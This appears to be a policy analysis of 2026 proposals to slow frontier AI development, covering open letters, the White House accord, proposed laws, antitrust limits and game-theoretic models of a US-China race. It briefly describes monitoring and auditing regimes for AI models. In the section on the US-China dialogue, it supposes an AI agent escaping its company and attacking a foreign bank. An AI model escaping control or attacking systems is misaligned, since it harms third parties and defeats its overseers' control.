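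The idea of developers slowing down together predates this year's proposals. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The scheme needed reliable tests and a way to coordinate without violating antitrust law, and developers still lack both.

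On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

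Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". His plan had three steps:

- Developers would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry would work together to govern the pace of AI.
- The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company could take the other two steps alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise that even the first step is limited, because outside evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything.

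The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's and AMD's chief executives and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

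- It monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking that nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can presumably choose its own auditor and tests. The accord also sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop the next one.

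The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan used, has proposed a plan based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under such a rule, a developer could continue as soon as it made a convincing case, but not before. The pace would depend on who judged the case and how demanding they were.

### The two plans of 30 November

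Two new plans appeared on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for a law. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
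- Evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period is meant to slow AI research automation. Suppose a developer would otherwise finish a new model every six months, using each one to help build the next as soon as it is finished. A 90-day wait would lengthen that to nine months at most, and probably less, because staff could keep working with the older model.

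A rule making developers wait before using a new model for research wouldn't by itself close a gap between them. If one finishes a model two months before its rival and each waits three months, the first can still start using its model for research two months earlier. But the rule would slow the growth of the gap in capability and give officials time to learn about a model before it sped up its developer's work.

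OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Unlike many benchmarks, perplexity has no ceiling. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also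 can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who verifies it | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nobody | All development |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the first step only | Evaluators inside the companies | The pace, until governments and companies agree on one |
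| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Capability, pace and release |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Frontier developers under US law, if Congress passes it | Public agencies or licensed testers, with power to block a model | Developers in other countries |
| OpenAI's shared limits, November | Any developer that agrees | Not specified | The level of the first limit and the penalty for breaking it |

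### What has happened since October

By early December, the proposals had produced a few voluntary steps but no law. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. The employees had asked for a common measure, among other tools, but this one is still crude.

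Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. More industry leaders were calling for rules by then. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. But Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

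The companies kept releasing products. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic released a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October, the same day OpenAI began introducing a new ChatGPT interface. These launches aren't good evidence of bad faith, because a company can sell cheaper models while slowing work on its most capable one. The three flagship releases in November are harder to reconcile with a slower pace, though the companies may have finished most of the work on them before September.

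The accord could still matter if it leads to binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became legally binding only later.

### Would a shared pace protect the leaders?

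Critics have called the developers' informal agreement a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to raise their profits. Developers that agreed to slow down could spend less on research, keep their prices up and worry less about being overtaken, while their customers would wait longer for better models.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and evaluations are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many small companies adapting models for their own purposes cannot. If the rules cost $100 million a year, for example, Anthropic would pay less than 0.2% of its recent annualized revenue, while a start-up with $50 million of revenue would have to close.

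Congress could apply the rules only to developers above a high threshold of compute or capability, so that a small company adapting an existing model would be exempt. This wouldn't satisfy everyone who worries about safety, since people can download small models and remove their safeguards. A start-up would also lose the exemption as it neared the frontier, just as it began to threaten the leaders.

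A shared limit on capability could also help followers. If the leaders had to stop at a threshold until they had proved that their safeguards worked, a developer six months behind could reach it while they waited. The leaders' technical advantage would shrink, although they would still have more customers, money and chips. A rule that only required audits would add to followers' expenses without helping them catch up.

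Other critics think the plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, so encouraging others to copy them doesn't make up for speeding up the race. He acknowledges that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, a federal law that would override most state AI laws. A company that only wanted a light national rule would probably favour preemption.

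The best protection against a cartel would be to have someone other than the companies set the limit. A public body that had to publish its reasons and renew the rule every year or two would find it harder to favour the incumbents than a committee of their own staff. But a body that can block any model would itself be powerful and, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, developers would want courts to be able to overrule it quickly.

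### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most other cooperation. So developers can probably share testing methods and accident reports. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and each can decide on its own to slow down. An agreement to stop training above some level or to delay new models is legally much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

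A good motive may not be enough to justify an agreement between competitors to limit competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court held that competitors can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

European Union law forbids agreements that limit technical development, and an agreement between AI developers to slow down fits that description quite closely. The law allows an exception if the agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner exhaust systems. AI developers would have a better argument, since their agreement would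 be meant to reduce harm, but they would still have to prove that a less restrictive one wouldn't work.

Users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists the case among the quarter's main developments in AI. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement rather than reaching the same opinion separately. The clearest promise that Anthropic and OpenAI have both made is to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit what either can sell.

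AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law allows genuine safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance from the agencies. Guidance would be safer than a broad exemption because it could permit specific kinds of cooperation without protecting an agreement on prices.

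The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, reportedly over the safety of their AI. One of its officials confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. The investigation began before Amodei's first essay, so the calls for a slower pace can't have prompted it. The commission hasn't announced any findings.

Amodei's approach largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to comply with a law aren't making an agreement with one another. He also argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". But such a law would apply only in the United States.

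### Would another country gain?

The most common objection to a slower pace is that China would take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued this after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. It pointed out that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

In the basic model of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two equally matched countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and gets the larger benefit, but the other also gains by adopting the technology later.

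An example with invented numbers shows how the danger changes the pace two countries choose. Suppose arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 4. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first and an expected payoff of 7. If only one hurries, it is sure to arrive first, but the extra danger lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount.

| Extra danger costs each country | Both go at the normal pace | One hurries alone | Both hurry |
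|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 each | 8 for the one that hurries, 2 for the other | 5 each |
| 4 | 7 each | 6 for the one that hurries, 0 for the other | 3 each |

When the danger reduces payoffs by 2, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 7, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger reduces payoffs by 4, a country prefers the normal pace if it expects its rival to do the same. But if it expects the rival to hurry, it will still hurry, because holding back wouldn't protect it from the rival's dangerous AI.

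Abraham and colleagues reach the same general conclusion. Countries tend to race if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. If the risk is greater, they might still race, but cooperation is more stable. An agreement would therefore be most useful when both governments already believe a race would be very dangerous.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country can be ahead. Each country can pause to make its AI as safe as possible or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, against it. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Four outcomes are possible.

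| Outcome | Leading country | Following country | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both consider a catastrophe so costly that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to | Both prefer a shared pause but fear that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader is far enough ahead to pause, and the follower sees a small chance to overtake |
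| Preemption | Races | Races | The countries are close, and both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe |

A rough calculation shows how large C must be for a pause to hold. Suppose the countries are level and W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then sure to win the race, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Breaking the pause is better only if C is less than about 2.3, so a country that considered the catastrophe three times as bad as victory is good would keep to the pause. If W is 0.7, so that the loser still gets 0.3, the threshold falls to about 1.3. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is more stable when neither side knows whether superintelligence is possible.

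In their model, a United States that paused while well ahead could end up in Subversion if China was less worried about the danger. China's average lag of about seven months might allow a short pause but not a long one. The risk would be smaller if Beijing also thought that losing control of AI would be a disaster for China.

The 15% figure is a judgement based on expert surveys, and governments' beliefs about the cost are even harder to measure. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but this is weak evidence of either government's intentions. The study has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition.

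Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. They warn that the United States could lose a race it had provoked, start a war or lose control of its own AI. If they are right about China, the United States would give up less by holding back than critics of restraint think. But Alibaba's investment shows that at least one Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, and China's government could change its mind more quickly than the United States could rebuild a lost lead.

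Amodei wants to slow developers at home without giving up that lead. He has asked Congress to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment by passing the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from using American data centres remotely and to crack down on distillation. These measures could make a domestic slowdown less risky for the United States. But they could also make China less willing to cooperate, because a United States that slows its own developers while keeping tight export controls still looks to Beijing like a rival trying to stay ahead.

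### The US–China dialogue

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. At the end of that month, Amodei praised the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation but didn't mention any agreement on the pace of development.

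A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But a hotline wouldn't limit what either country builds or let them inspect each other's data centres.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI is harder to inspect, because officials can count missiles but can't tell how capable a model is from outside a data centre. Rival countries could begin by agreeing on how to measure capability and when to tell each other about a large training run. That would give each side some warning of what the other was building, whereas an incident hotline would be used only after something had gone wrong.
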